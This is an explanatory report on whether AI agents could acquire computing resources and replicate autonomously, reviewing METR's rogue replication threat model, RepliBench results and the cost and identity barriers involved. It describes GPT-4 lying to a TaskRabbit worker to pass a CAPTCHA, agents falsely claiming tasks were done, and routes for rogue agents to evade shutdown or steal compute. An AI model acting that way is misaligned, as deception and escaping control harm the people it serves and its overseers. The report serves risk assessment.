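# How hard it is in practice for an AI agent to acquire computing resources on its own

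## What an AI agent needs in order to run, and the three ways to get it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and operate other programs. Every agent runs on computers that somebody owns and pays for. The owner is usually an AI company or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet), and can stop the agent by switching the machine off.

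Researchers who study loss of control over AI ask how an agent could keep running after its developer wanted it stopped. It would need compute (processing power) on machines the developer does not control. The researchers use the term "autonomous replication" for an AI system obtaining this compute and running copies of itself on it without human help. How close this danger is depends a good deal on practical details, such as what a machine costs, who checks the customer's identity, and how soon anyone notices a strange program or an unpaid bill.

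### Its own weights, or somebody else's API

A trained model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. To write each token (a word or a piece of one), a computer has to do calculations on the text so far using billions of these weights. Ordinary processors can do this slowly, but GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once, are fast if the weights fit in their memory. The rest of an agent is a small program that sends text to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the results.

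The small program and the model can run on different machines. An agent that holds its own weights needs GPUs, but one that reaches its model through an API, a paid connection to a model on someone else's machines, needs only a cheap computer, an internet connection and an account in good standing.

If an agent runs through an API, another company can shut it off. The price-tracking company Ornn points out in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) that closed models run only where their developers authorise it. An agent built on a closed model could copy its small program to a new computer, but it would still need the developer, or a cloud provider the developer had approved, to answer each request, and either could close the account. To avoid this, the agent would also have to take the model's weights, which AI companies guard.

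Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, give any single provider less control over who can use them. Ornn counted eighteen to twenty-two competing providers for several popular ones on a single marketplace. A customer turned away by one provider can go to another, though each still expects payment.

The models available this way are strong at some of the relevant work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, against 66.4% for the closed model Claude Opus 5.5. It did far worse at rebuilding whole programs, scoring 31.5 against 65.0. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written through its own API. An agent that read 100 million tokens in a month and wrote 5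 million would owe $250.

### Memory, and the monthly bill

For an agent with its own weights, the memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the bytes each one takes up. Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the files to a half or a quarter of that size, usually with a small loss of quality.

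Qwen3.6-27B, for example, is an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. NVIDIA (2026) distributes a 4-bit version that anyone may use, commercially or otherwise. At 2 bytes each, the parameters take up 54 GB. One H100, the data-centre GPU that NVIDIA released in 2022, has 80 GB of memory, which leaves 26 GB for the text the agent is working on. BestHub's *Qwen3.6-27B Open‑Source* gives the same 54 GB figure and adds that the 8-bit version runs on a single 48 GB card.

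A trillion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each take up 500 GB. That is more than six H100s can hold, and GPU servers usually come with eight, so the natural choice is a machine with eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total. Real files are larger than this calculation suggests. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a user guide from the Discoverer supercomputer centre, lists the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, an older trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, at about 594 GB. According to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, the file is larger because Moonshot stores only part of the model at 4 bits and the rest at 16.

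So eight H100s hold this model with only about 46 GB left over. vLLM is a widely used program that runs models on GPUs. Its guide, *Kimi K2.6*, lists a requirement of about 640 GB for Moonshot's own 4-bit files, but reports a successful test of those files only on a machine with eight H200s, which have 141 GB each. It also reports a successful test of a separate 4-bit version from NVIDIA on four B300s, a newer GPU. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, the guide for a rival program, lists a minimum of 140 GB per GPU. An agent working through long tasks would want the eight H200s.

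The newest open-weight models are too large for either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is the same size, and the cloud provider Hyperstack measured its downloaded files at 1,561 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends running K3 on eight B300s, which are among the most expensive GPUs to rent.

A month has about 730 hours, so the monthly bill is the number of GPUs times the hourly price times 730. The prices below are for 28 November 2026 and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

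| Model | Size of weights | Machine | Price per GPU-hour | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits | 54 GB | one H100 | $2.95 | about $2,150 |
| 1 trillion, mostly 4 bits, tight fit | 594 GB | eight H100s | $2.95 | about $17,200 |
| 1 trillion, mostly 4 bits, with room to work | 594 GB | eight H200s | $6.88 | about $40,200 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,561 GB | eight B300s | $10.85 | about $63,400 |

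A particular customer's price can differ from these figures by a factor of two. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the price of an H100 in completed rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53. Amazon charged $47.76 an hour for a prepaid machine with eight H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a price survey that the consultancy updated in October 2026. That is nearly $35,000 a month, twice what the same hardware costs at the late-November price. Customers can also pay less by renting machines that the provider may take back when it needs them. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on such machines for $64 an hour, or about $46,700 a month.

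An agent that would pay $250 a month for an API would pay $63,400 a month to run a model of the same size on a GPU machine. The comparison favors the API because a GPU machine can answer many requests at once, and one agent would leave most of it idle. The two options would cost the same for roughly 250 such agents, if a single machine can serve that many. For one agent on a small budget, the API is much cheaper. Running its own weights makes sense for an agent with many copies, or for one that no API company will serve.

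An agent with enough money may still be unable to rent a machine. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found no GPUs of any type left to rent on demand, and the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. The shortage also affected the A100, an older chip than the H100. Ornn found that customers were renting 74% of the listed A100s on 1 March and 90% on 1 September, although providers had listed 13% more of them.

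In September, a Korean news site reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) that the H100's hourly rental price had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28, as companies that could not get newer chips turned to it. The H100's price had fallen somewhat by late November, but the H200's rose 14.7% in a single week. Such shortages most affect customers who want whole machines of the newest type. Someone looking for one older GPU could probably find it, since a tenth of the A100s on the market were still available.

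### Buying, using and taking

An agent can get compute in three ways. It can buy it, use for its own ends compute that someone gave it for another purpose, or take it from people who never gave it any. Each way has different barriers, which come in a fairly fixed order.

A buyer needs money and a way to pay that the seller accepts. Banks and payment companies run identity checks (often called KYC, for "know your customer"), and a cloud provider may run its own when the account opens. An agent has no passport, face or phone to pass these checks with. The buyer then needs the provider's approval, mainly in the form of a quota, which limits how many machines of a given kind an account may start. New accounts often have a low GPU quota or none, and staff may ask what the customer plans to do with a larger one. Finally, a machine has to be available. An agent that buys API access doesn't need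 a GPU quota or a free machine, but it still faces the same payment and identity requirements.

An agent that already runs on a powerful machine avoids most of these obstacles. The AI company training it, or the customer who has set it to work on a large computing job, has already paid the bill, passed the checks and found the chips. The agent still has to get past security, starting with the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Its credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to an account or machine) may also give it only limited access. Finally, it has to avoid detection, since the owner can see what the hardware is doing and has good reason to check when an expensive machine slows down.

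An agent that takes computing resources without permission must first get past security by obtaining someone's credential or finding a flaw in their software. Even then, the victim may not have anything useful. Most of the world's computers have no GPU that could hold even the 54 GB model, and a hijacked cloud account is limited to its owner's quota. An agent with its own weights must also copy them to the new machine. Copying 594 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 80 minutes, and network monitoring can detect a transfer of that size.

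People have long stolen compute this way. In cryptojacking, criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. In LLMjacking, they use stolen credentials to run AI models through an API at the account owner's expense.

The last barrier on all three routes is keeping the machine. A provider shuts down a customer who stops paying or whose card turns out to be stolen. A company that finds an unexplained process on its hardware can end it, and the victim of an intrusion can change the passwords and wipe the disk. An agent could try to collect machines faster than it loses them. The average number it holds is then the rate at which it gains machines times the average time it keeps each one. If it gained two machines a week and kept each for three days, it would hold an average of six-sevenths of a machine. If it kept each for a month, it would hold eight or nine, so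 slow detection can help such an agent as much as skill at breaking in.

### What the evidence can show

Some of the evidence comes from simulated tests, in which researchers tell an agent to carry out one of these steps against mock services or on the researchers' own machines. RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a large set of such tasks. Researchers can run the same task many times, count the successes and compare models from different years. But mock cloud providers don't check for fraud as real ones do, and success at separate steps is weak evidence that an agent could complete the whole chain.

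If an agent has an 80% chance of getting past each of six barriers, it has about a 26% chance of getting past all six. With three independent attempts at each barrier, that rises to about 95%. The same test results can support either figure, depending on whether a failed attempt has consequences. It rarely does in a simulation, but a real provider may block the account after one failure.

Accidents, in which an agent working on another task tries to get compute nobody meant it to have, involve real systems and real defences. They also show what an agent does when nobody has asked it to seek compute. But a case is published only if the company notices it and decides to disclose it, so the most important failures of detection are missing from the record. The published cases also give no rate, since outsiders seldom learn how many uneventful runs came before. And the agent usually starts inside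 the company, with access that an outsider would have to gain.

Human crime provides the longest record of evidence, with determined attackers facing determined defenders. It can prove that a barrier is passable, but not that an agent could pass it, because criminals have documents, phones and accomplices, and can appear in person. Criminals also have different computing needs. They can earn some money by running cryptocurrency mining software on almost any computer, and they lose little when a machine becomes unavailable, whereas a trillion-parameter model needs eight large GPUs working together and stops if it loses one. However, an agent can work around the clock in many copies, which few criminal groups can match. Analysts who want an overall estimate, like the one METR made in 2024 for agents that try to scale up, have to combine such records with their own assumptions.

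Most of this evidence concerns whether an agent can acquire compute, not whether it would try. A test that orders the agent to rent a server measures its ability, but not what it would do without the order. A refusal in such a test doesn't show that the agent lacks the ability, and people who have a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing. An accident does provide evidence about whether an agent would try, but only for one model in one setting.

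An agent might try to acquire more compute because compute helps with almost any goal. But most agents do short, narrow jobs for which the machine they have is enough. A criminal or a curious hobbyist could also tell an open-weight model to support itself, and then only the difficulty of getting compute would stop it.

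## METR's 2024 estimate of how far a rogue agent could scale

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which tried to work out how large a population of uncontrolled AI agents could grow. All three worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They started with agents that already had their own weights, because a developer had released the weights or lost control of them. The agents would then need to earn money, spend it on chips, and stop the authorities from switching the chips off. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* found no decisive barrier to a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

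That finding is weaker than a prediction, because it means only that for each step METR could describe a method that looked feasible for a competent agent. METR did not prove that any agent could take all the steps in a row, and it relied heavily on what human criminals manage to do.

### Revenue

The essay's best-known figure concerns business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a company's staff to send money to the wrong account. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For 5% to be at least $200 million, the whole market must be worth at least $4 billion a year.

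At Moonshot's 2026 API prices, a lightly used agent costs about $250 a month, or $3,000 a year. If all of it went to compute, $200 million would pay for about 67,000 such agents for a year. A million of them would cost $3 billion a year, or three-quarters of that $4 billion. A modest share of the income from one kind of crime could therefore fund the lower part of METR's range, but the upper part would take much cheaper compute or many other sources of income.

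The weak point of the estimate is the 5% market share. The size of a market shows that victims exist and that criminals can reach them, but not how much a new entrant would take. Existing gangs can download the same open-weight models, and they already have accounts ready to receive the money. Victims also lose more than criminals earn, since banks recover some of the money and the people who move it keep a cut.

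METR's premises about revenue and identity are partly linked. Business email fraud usually pays out by bank transfer, so the agent needs a bank account in somebody's name before it has earned anything. An identity check that keeps it from renting a server could therefore also cut off the income meant to pay for the server.

An agent might earn money honestly instead. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post from six months before METR's essay, reduced the problem to whether an agent can continuously earn $1 an hour if a GPU costs $1 an hour. If it can earn slightly more, it can save up for a second copy, and the two can pay for others. The population then grows exponentially until something limits it, which Segerie expected to happen eventually. At the prices of late November 2026, the agent would have to clear $2.95 an hour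 to keep one H100, or about $55 to keep eight H200s.

A commenter replied that companies would run the same kind of agent legally. Competition among them would push the price of an agent's work down, or the price of compute up, until the two were about equal, leaving a rogue agent no surplus to grow on. This is a good argument that a rogue agent couldn't grow on honest income, especially since large companies get discounts on compute that small customers don't. It applies less to fraud, where legal companies don't compete, and hardly at all to an agent that steals its compute.

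Since 2024, companies and hobbyists have let agents run shops, raise funds and try to cover their own costs. Those agents' earnings are better evidence for this premise than the size of any market.

### Chips without a legal identity

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes accepted that a rogue agent could find it harder to buy GPUs because it is not a legal person, but they thought agents could probably get past basic identity checks. They also pointed to gaming graphics cards, which are sold openly in shops. By their estimate, these cards supplied about 10% of the computing power then used to run AI models.

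The gaming cards are less useful to a large agent than that share suggests. A typical high-end card of 2024 had 24 GB of memory, so the 594 GB files of Kimi K2.6 would fill twenty-five of them, with almost no memory left to run the model. The agent would also need human helpers to plug the cards in, and they could change their minds or talk to the police.

Commenters on Segerie's post had already argued over whether a government could stop rogue agents from paying for compute. One, who was sceptical of the whole threat, thought the crimes would be hard to stop but the payments relatively easy. There is a good case for this. The companies that rent out large GPU machines are registered businesses with a lot to lose, and a government can order them to check their customers. It has no such control over whether the public falls for fraud. Large purchases also stand out. Another commenter guessed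 that the weights of a future frontier model might take up 5 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, enough to fill eight to twelve machines with eight H100s each. At late-November prices, running a single working copy on those machines would cost between $138,000 and $206,000 a month.

The best reply was that the controls would have to cover everyone who buys or rents even one eight-GPU machine, which ordinary businesses do all the time. Many GPUs are already scattered around the world untracked, and any country that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to keep its rules loose. One participant reported renting three eight-GPU machines the week before without any identity check. But the person who argued this side at greatest length conceded that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, that the agents would probably never hold as much as 5% of it, and that their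 position would get worse as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully.

Much of the dispute depends on how many machines the agents need. If one eight-GPU machine can serve 250 lightly used agents, a thousand agents need only four machines, while a million need 4,000 machines with 32,000 GPUs. Checks that catch only large customers would miss the thousand agents but have many chances to catch the million. The side that argues payment is hard to block is therefore right about METR's lower figure, at least under the rules of 2024, but the other side has the stronger case when the agents number in the millions.

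The participants also disagreed about how well governments could work together to limit rogue agents. The sceptic argued that if governments could agree to slow down AI companies, they could also agree to restrict rogue agents. The reply was that companies are easier to find and stop because they have offices and employees. On this view, capable rogue agents might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

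Later evidence on identity checks comes from an agent that tried to open an account and from human fraudsters' long history of signing up with cloud providers.

### Resisting shutdown

METR assumed that the authorities would try to shut the agents down. It suggested that the agents could spread themselves over many small clusters of machines, and after talking to experts it concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of the clusters hidden. This conclusion depends heavily on the agents' competence, because they would have to avoid serious mistakes at every site for as long as they operated, while investigators could keep trying to find them.

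Human crime groups offer some support for this, since governments have often failed to eliminate hacker networks and insurgencies, even with large resources. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a forum post about agents that copy themselves, cites the malware Emotet. In 2021 law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

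But a gang that loses its servers still has its members, who can wait for months at little expense and then rebuild. An agent that loses its last machine stops running, and even if a copy of its weights survives on a disk, a person or another agent has to start it again. Hiding is also expensive for an agent that rents GPUs, because it has to keep paying for them while it earns nothing. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a method that exposes one cluster may expose others.

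The comparison favours the agents in other ways. Police can't arrest an agent or offer it a lighter sentence for naming its partners. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research organisation Palisade, points out that a spreading population of agents would have no single off switch. It also notes that agents acting on their own initiative face barriers that agents released by a person do not.

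*Personality Self-Replicators* covers agents that reach their model through an API. The files that distinguish such an agent take up only about 50 kilobytes, so it can copy them almost instantly, but its host, model provider and payment company can each cut it off. *Personality Self-Replicators* concludes that shutdown could be anything from simple to very difficult. The difficult cases combine an open-weight model with hosting that no single company controls. Somebody also has to notice the agent first, and one that does no visible harm looks much like any other web program.

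It is also uncertain how hard governments would try. One participant in the 2024 discussion, who took the threat seriously, put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at around 60%. The most direct evidence on this premise is how long intruders have kept the machines they took, both in human attacks on cloud accounts and in the 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

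### Barely capable agents, and METR's priorities

METR's researchers disagreed about whether agents with only the minimum abilities for replication would ever reach a large scale. Small differences in ability matter greatly because growth compounds. A hundred agents growing by 10% a month would take about six years to reach 100,000, but only seventeen months at 50% a month. If they shrank by 10% a month, fewer than thirty would be left after a year. An agent that barely covers its costs would spend those six years competing with newer models and facing better defences.

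METR later gave lower priority to setting a separate evaluation threshold for rogue replication, meaning a level of ability at which a developer would have to take extra precautions. The disagreement shows why such a threshold is hard to justify. If agents that have just reached it remain few in number and have little money, the danger doesn't suddenly rise at that point. METR still considered some of the underlying abilities worth testing, such as working alone and adapting to obstacles, because they can add to other risks.

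The sceptic in the forum discussion had gone further, arguing that rogue agents would live on the fringes of society and fend off constant attempts to remove them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less compute. Meanwhile, the companies would be giving millions of other models access to sensitive work, and any untrustworthy ones would be in a much better position to do harm. METR has since studied that danger too. Wijk co-led its 2026 research on what models could get away with inside the companies that built them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

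Another participant defended replication as a measure of risk. If a model can't rent a server and keep it running, it probably can't do much direct damage on its own, so a failed replication test puts a rough upper limit on several dangers. That limit doesn't cover a model misusing the access its own developer gives it.

METR returned to the subject in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Rogue replication was one of two threats it examined as possible forerunners of an AI takeover. METR measured the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. The model's time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, or only about 30 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. From past trends, METR calculated that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would reach at most 13 hours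 and 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication, so it judged the threat very unlikely over the following six months.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2026 METR estimate that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes would double three times to about 21.6 hours by November 2026, just past the level that METR had called too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, sets a higher threshold for autonomous replication, the ability to complete tasks that take weeks. The same trend would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around July 2027.

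Some forecasters expected much faster spread. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a 2025 scenario that branches off from the forecast *AI 2027*, described about 100,000 rogue agents by November 2026, most of them earning money for the people who had launched them. In the scenario, strict identity checks at cloud providers begin only in 2027, over the objections of providers that profit from the agents' business. November 2026 passed without any public report of rogue agents in such numbers. This counts against the scenario's dates, but less against METR's essay, which argued that large-scale replication was feasible and set no date for it.

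Time horizons also don't account for METR's other reason for doubt in 2025, that its coding tasks involve no opponent. An agent hiding from fraud teams and police must be far more reliable than one writing software, and METR had seen agents that could solve hour-long programming problems make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

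## RepliBench: testing the steps in simulation

A more direct way to judge whether an agent could acquire compute is to give it the tasks involved, such as renting a server or passing an identity check, and count how often it succeeds. METR, then called ARC Evals, started doing this in 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute published a much larger test of the same kind, RepliBench, in April 2025.

### GPT-4, the CAPTCHA and other early tests

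ARC Evals' best-known finding is that GPT-4 lied to a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, but the agent had a lot of help. According to *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers gave it an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, along with an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. Their prompt also supplied the plan to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The agent had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf.

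The worker opened the account, but the login page showed another CAPTCHA. The agent proposed handing it to a second copy of itself, which couldn't see images either, and a researcher replaced this proposal with a hint to ask the worker again. When the worker asked, with a laugh, whether the customer was a robot, the agent replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the agent submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the run without the agent having logged in.

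The agent came up with the lie itself and successfully deceived a person. But the researchers supplied the money, the phone number and the hiring account, so the episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have acquired anything by itself. Newer models can read images, so they no longer need a helper for the reason this agent did.

For its first public report, later in 2023, ARC Evals stopped helping agents that got stuck. It gave four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude twelve tasks, which ranged from finding information in a file to retraining a small open-weight model. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the harder ones, an agent had to obtain a volunteer student's university password with a fake email. It researched a different person with the same name and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web host's page. A commenter on the report suspected that an average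 human programmer could finish most of the tasks with the same text-only tools.

Two of the tasks involved running AI models on Amazon's cloud, but ARC Evals provided the account, so these tests too left out the identity check and the quota. The results also depended on details of training. The public version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had not trained it for anything resembling replication.

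Google DeepMind ran related tests, which it calls self-proliferation tests, on agents built on its Gemini 1.0 models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the agents did not come close to succeeding on most of the tasks, and DeepMind published a fuller account of the tests in 2024. All these models were superseded long ago, and their scores are now useful mainly as the starting point of a trend.

### What RepliBench contains

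The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 families. The Institute chose them by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. They start from a possible accident, list what would have to happen for it to occur, and do the same for each item on the list. The Institute started from an agent replicating across the internet and worked down to skills small enough to test. The first level of its tree has four domains.

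| Domain | What the agent must be able to do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy its own weights out of a controlled environment | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or compute to run new copies | Sign up for a simulated cloud account |
| Replicating onto compute | Install working copies on new machines | Make a copy that can then copy itself again |
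| Persistence | Keep the machines and avoid coming back under human control | Build a system that controls a network of machines |

Many families contain easier and harder variants. In the weights family, for example, the strength of the security varies, and in some tasks the weights are encrypted. The agents work in a sandbox, and the Institute uses mock versions of outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers where it can. An agent that signs up for the mock cloud account has to complete simulated email and text-message checks.

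### Success in ten tries

The Institute reports RepliBench results as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. A model that completes a task on one try in ten has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten attempts, so its pass@10 is about 65%. A model that succeeds on 30% of single tries has a pass@10 of 97%. A model needs to succeed on only about one try in fifteen to reach a pass@10 of 50%.

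Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the seven models in the April 2025 tests. Its pass@10 was above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when the Institute counted only the hardest variants. These figures indicate how many of the skills the model could manage in ten tries, and its success rate on a single try could have been far lower.

A model's average pass@10 can't be calculated from its average success rate per attempt alone. For example, a model might succeed on 10% of all its attempts in each of two families of ten tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task in the first family, its pass@10 there is about 65%. If it always completes one task in the second family and never completes the other nine, its pass@10 there is 10%.

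Pass@10 is a fair guide to whether an agent will complete a step it can repeat freely, such as installing a program on a machine it already rents. It overstates the chance of passing an identity check if the provider blocks customers after one failure.

Pass@10 is also generous because a scoring program picks out the attempt that worked. An agent on its own would have to recognise its failures before it could correct them. This is easy if a server doesn't start, but much harder if a copy starts and then stops working a week later. In some RepliBench runs, models claimed to have completed a task when they had done nothing, and an agent that makes this mistake has no reason to try again.

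### Where the models succeeded and failed

According to the AI Security Institute, models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, start a machine of a suitable size and send cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

The models failed the identity check completely, making it the clearest barrier in RepliBench. The task was to fool a simple mock check with forged documents, and their forgeries were crude. The Institute concluded that agents would face significant barriers to using banks and similar services unless a person helped them. But it expected models to do better on the mock check in future, because image generators had improved since the tests. Real checks can be much stricter, for instance by comparing a document with official records.

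Models had trouble in the other three domains too. They struggled to get weights past the more realistic defences and to set up, from scratch, copies of themselves that would keep running. Getting a machine was easier for them than making good use of it, because a sign-up page guides the customer through each step, while a lasting deployment needs many parts to work together without anyone checking them.

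Some of the failures may reflect unwillingness, so the scores could understate the models' abilities. Models skipped parts of tasks that seemed ethically dubious, stopped early despite instructions, or noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

The Institute later checked whether models were deliberately doing badly to hide their abilities. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no mention of an intention to underperform in the models' written reasoning. That makes widespread deception unlikely, though the monitor would miss a model that didn't write down its intention.

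### From under 5% to over 60%

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60% on the same 11. These figures are average success rates over ten attempts per task, a stricter measure than pass@10.

The choice of measure can't explain a rise this large. What the rise means for any single barrier is harder to say, because the Institute does not list the eleven evaluations or explain why it left out the other nine. The eleven cover all four domains, but it is unclear whether they include the identity check.

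The Institute also published the best score in each domain for the third quarter of 2025: 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining compute, 46% for replicating onto compute and 70% for persistence. It summed up these results as models being good at the early steps and struggling with the later ones. The figures clearly support this for replicating onto compute. The best score for persistence, however, was only ten points below the best for obtaining weights, so the weakness there must lie mostly with the other four models in the comparison.

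A score of 84% for obtaining compute doesn't show that models could pass the identity check. In a domain with ten equally weighted tasks, a model could fail that check every time and still score 90%. The Institute didn't report a separate score for the check, which would be the domain's most useful result for judging how a model would fare with a real provider.

No RepliBench scores for models released in 2026 appear to be public, from the Institute or in the system cards that AI companies publish with new models. One reason may be that companies have less need to report them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that OpenAI's safety framework previously tracked self-replication as a risk that could delay a release, but now treats it as a subject for research.

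The 2025 scores are almost certainly out of date. If the average on the eleven evaluations had kept rising by about two percentage points a month, the best models would have passed 90% around September 2026. The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skill suggest that progress has been faster. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and two models released later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

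Over the fifteen months from September 2025 to December 2026, the length of the tasks would grow nearly fourfold if it doubled every eight months, and about ninefold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Hacking is only part of what RepliBench covers, but setting up programs on unfamiliar machines, the weakest domain in 2025, draws on many of the same skills.

### What failing or passing a step can prove

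The Institute designed RepliBench to support what it calls inability-based safety cases, arguments that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. If replication requires a step that a model reliably fails, the model probably can't replicate. ARC Evals used the same reasoning in 2023, when it judged that an agent unable to do almost all of its twelve tasks was unlikely to be capable of replication.

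The argument works only if the failed step can't be bypassed, and most steps in RepliBench can be. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights, and an agent that works through an API can do without them. An agent that breaks into other people's computers doesn't have to pass a cloud provider's identity check. So the models' complete failure on that check was evidence that they couldn't buy compute under a false name, but it didn't show that they couldn't get compute at all.

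Recent work at Anthropic makes this limitation more pressing. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. A population of such agents would not have to satisfy a provider or pay rent, though Zhou and Freeman expect that it would spread slowly, taking days to double. It would also be limited to models far weaker than those that need eight large GPUs.

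Passing every step separately is weaker evidence about whether an agent can complete the whole sequence than failing one. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the four top scores from 2025 were the chance of completing a single step on a single try. If failures were independent, the chance of completing all four steps would be 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22%. If failures fell in the same runs as often as possible, it would be 46%, the score of the weakest step. It could also be zero, because the four failure rates (20%, 16%, 54% and 30%) add up to more than 100%, so every run could include at least one failure. The scores alone don't show where in this range the actual chance lies.

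Completing the whole chain is also harder than completing each step separately because each RepliBench task begins from a starting point that the Institute has prepared correctly. In a real attempt, the agent would begin each step with whatever it had left behind in the previous one, including a wrong setting or a password it had failed to record. Zhou and Freeman saw this difference in models with up to 30 billion parameters, which could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to join them together. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed a simplified version of the whole chain, as did stronger models.

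By late 2026, the difficulty of joining the steps no longer reliably stopped strong models, at least in a test environment. Palisade's end-to-end test also suggests this. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without instructions.

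### What the mock services leave out

A mock cloud provider accepts or rejects the agent when the form is submitted, but a real one can keep checking for as long as the account is open. Its fraud team can compare the new customer with thousands of earlier ones, ask for more documents, or close the account when the first payment fails. The payment company and the bank can do the same.

An agent that is good at signing up may still keep few accounts if these later checks work well. For example, if an agent opened an account on 80% of its attempts and the provider closed 90% of fraudulent accounts on the first day, only 8% of attempts would produce an account that survived to the second day. The agent would need about twelve or thirteen attempts for each lasting account, and might need a new card, phone number and identity for each attempt. The 80% and 90% figures are invented, but they show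 why an agent that scores 84% against a mock provider could have a very low success rate against a real one.

Real services also impose time limits and other conditions that a test designer may not think to simulate. ARC Evals' agent failed to log in because its CAPTCHA expired, and a mock login page could easily have lacked that time limit. Persistence is particularly hard to simulate because a test runs for a limited time, while a rogue agent would have to keep paying its bills and avoiding notice for months.

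Some omissions make the tests harder than reality. The real internet has hundreds of companies that rent out computers, and an agent could look for the one with the weakest checks. It also has people who will help for money, as the TaskRabbit worker did, or because they want the agent to succeed. The Institute also acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, since it often can't train them further for the task and doesn't always build the best software around them. Improving that software for one leading model raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

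Simulations also leave out scarcity. RepliBench includes tasks about money and cloud accounts, but an agent in a simulation can't run out of real money or find that every GPU is taken. *SOCK* (2025), a smaller self-replication benchmark with five tasks based on ordinary command-line tools, also runs in a controlled environment.

The Institute's later hacking tests had a similar gap. In one, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the best completed about 22 steps on average. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and that models faced no consequences for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company.

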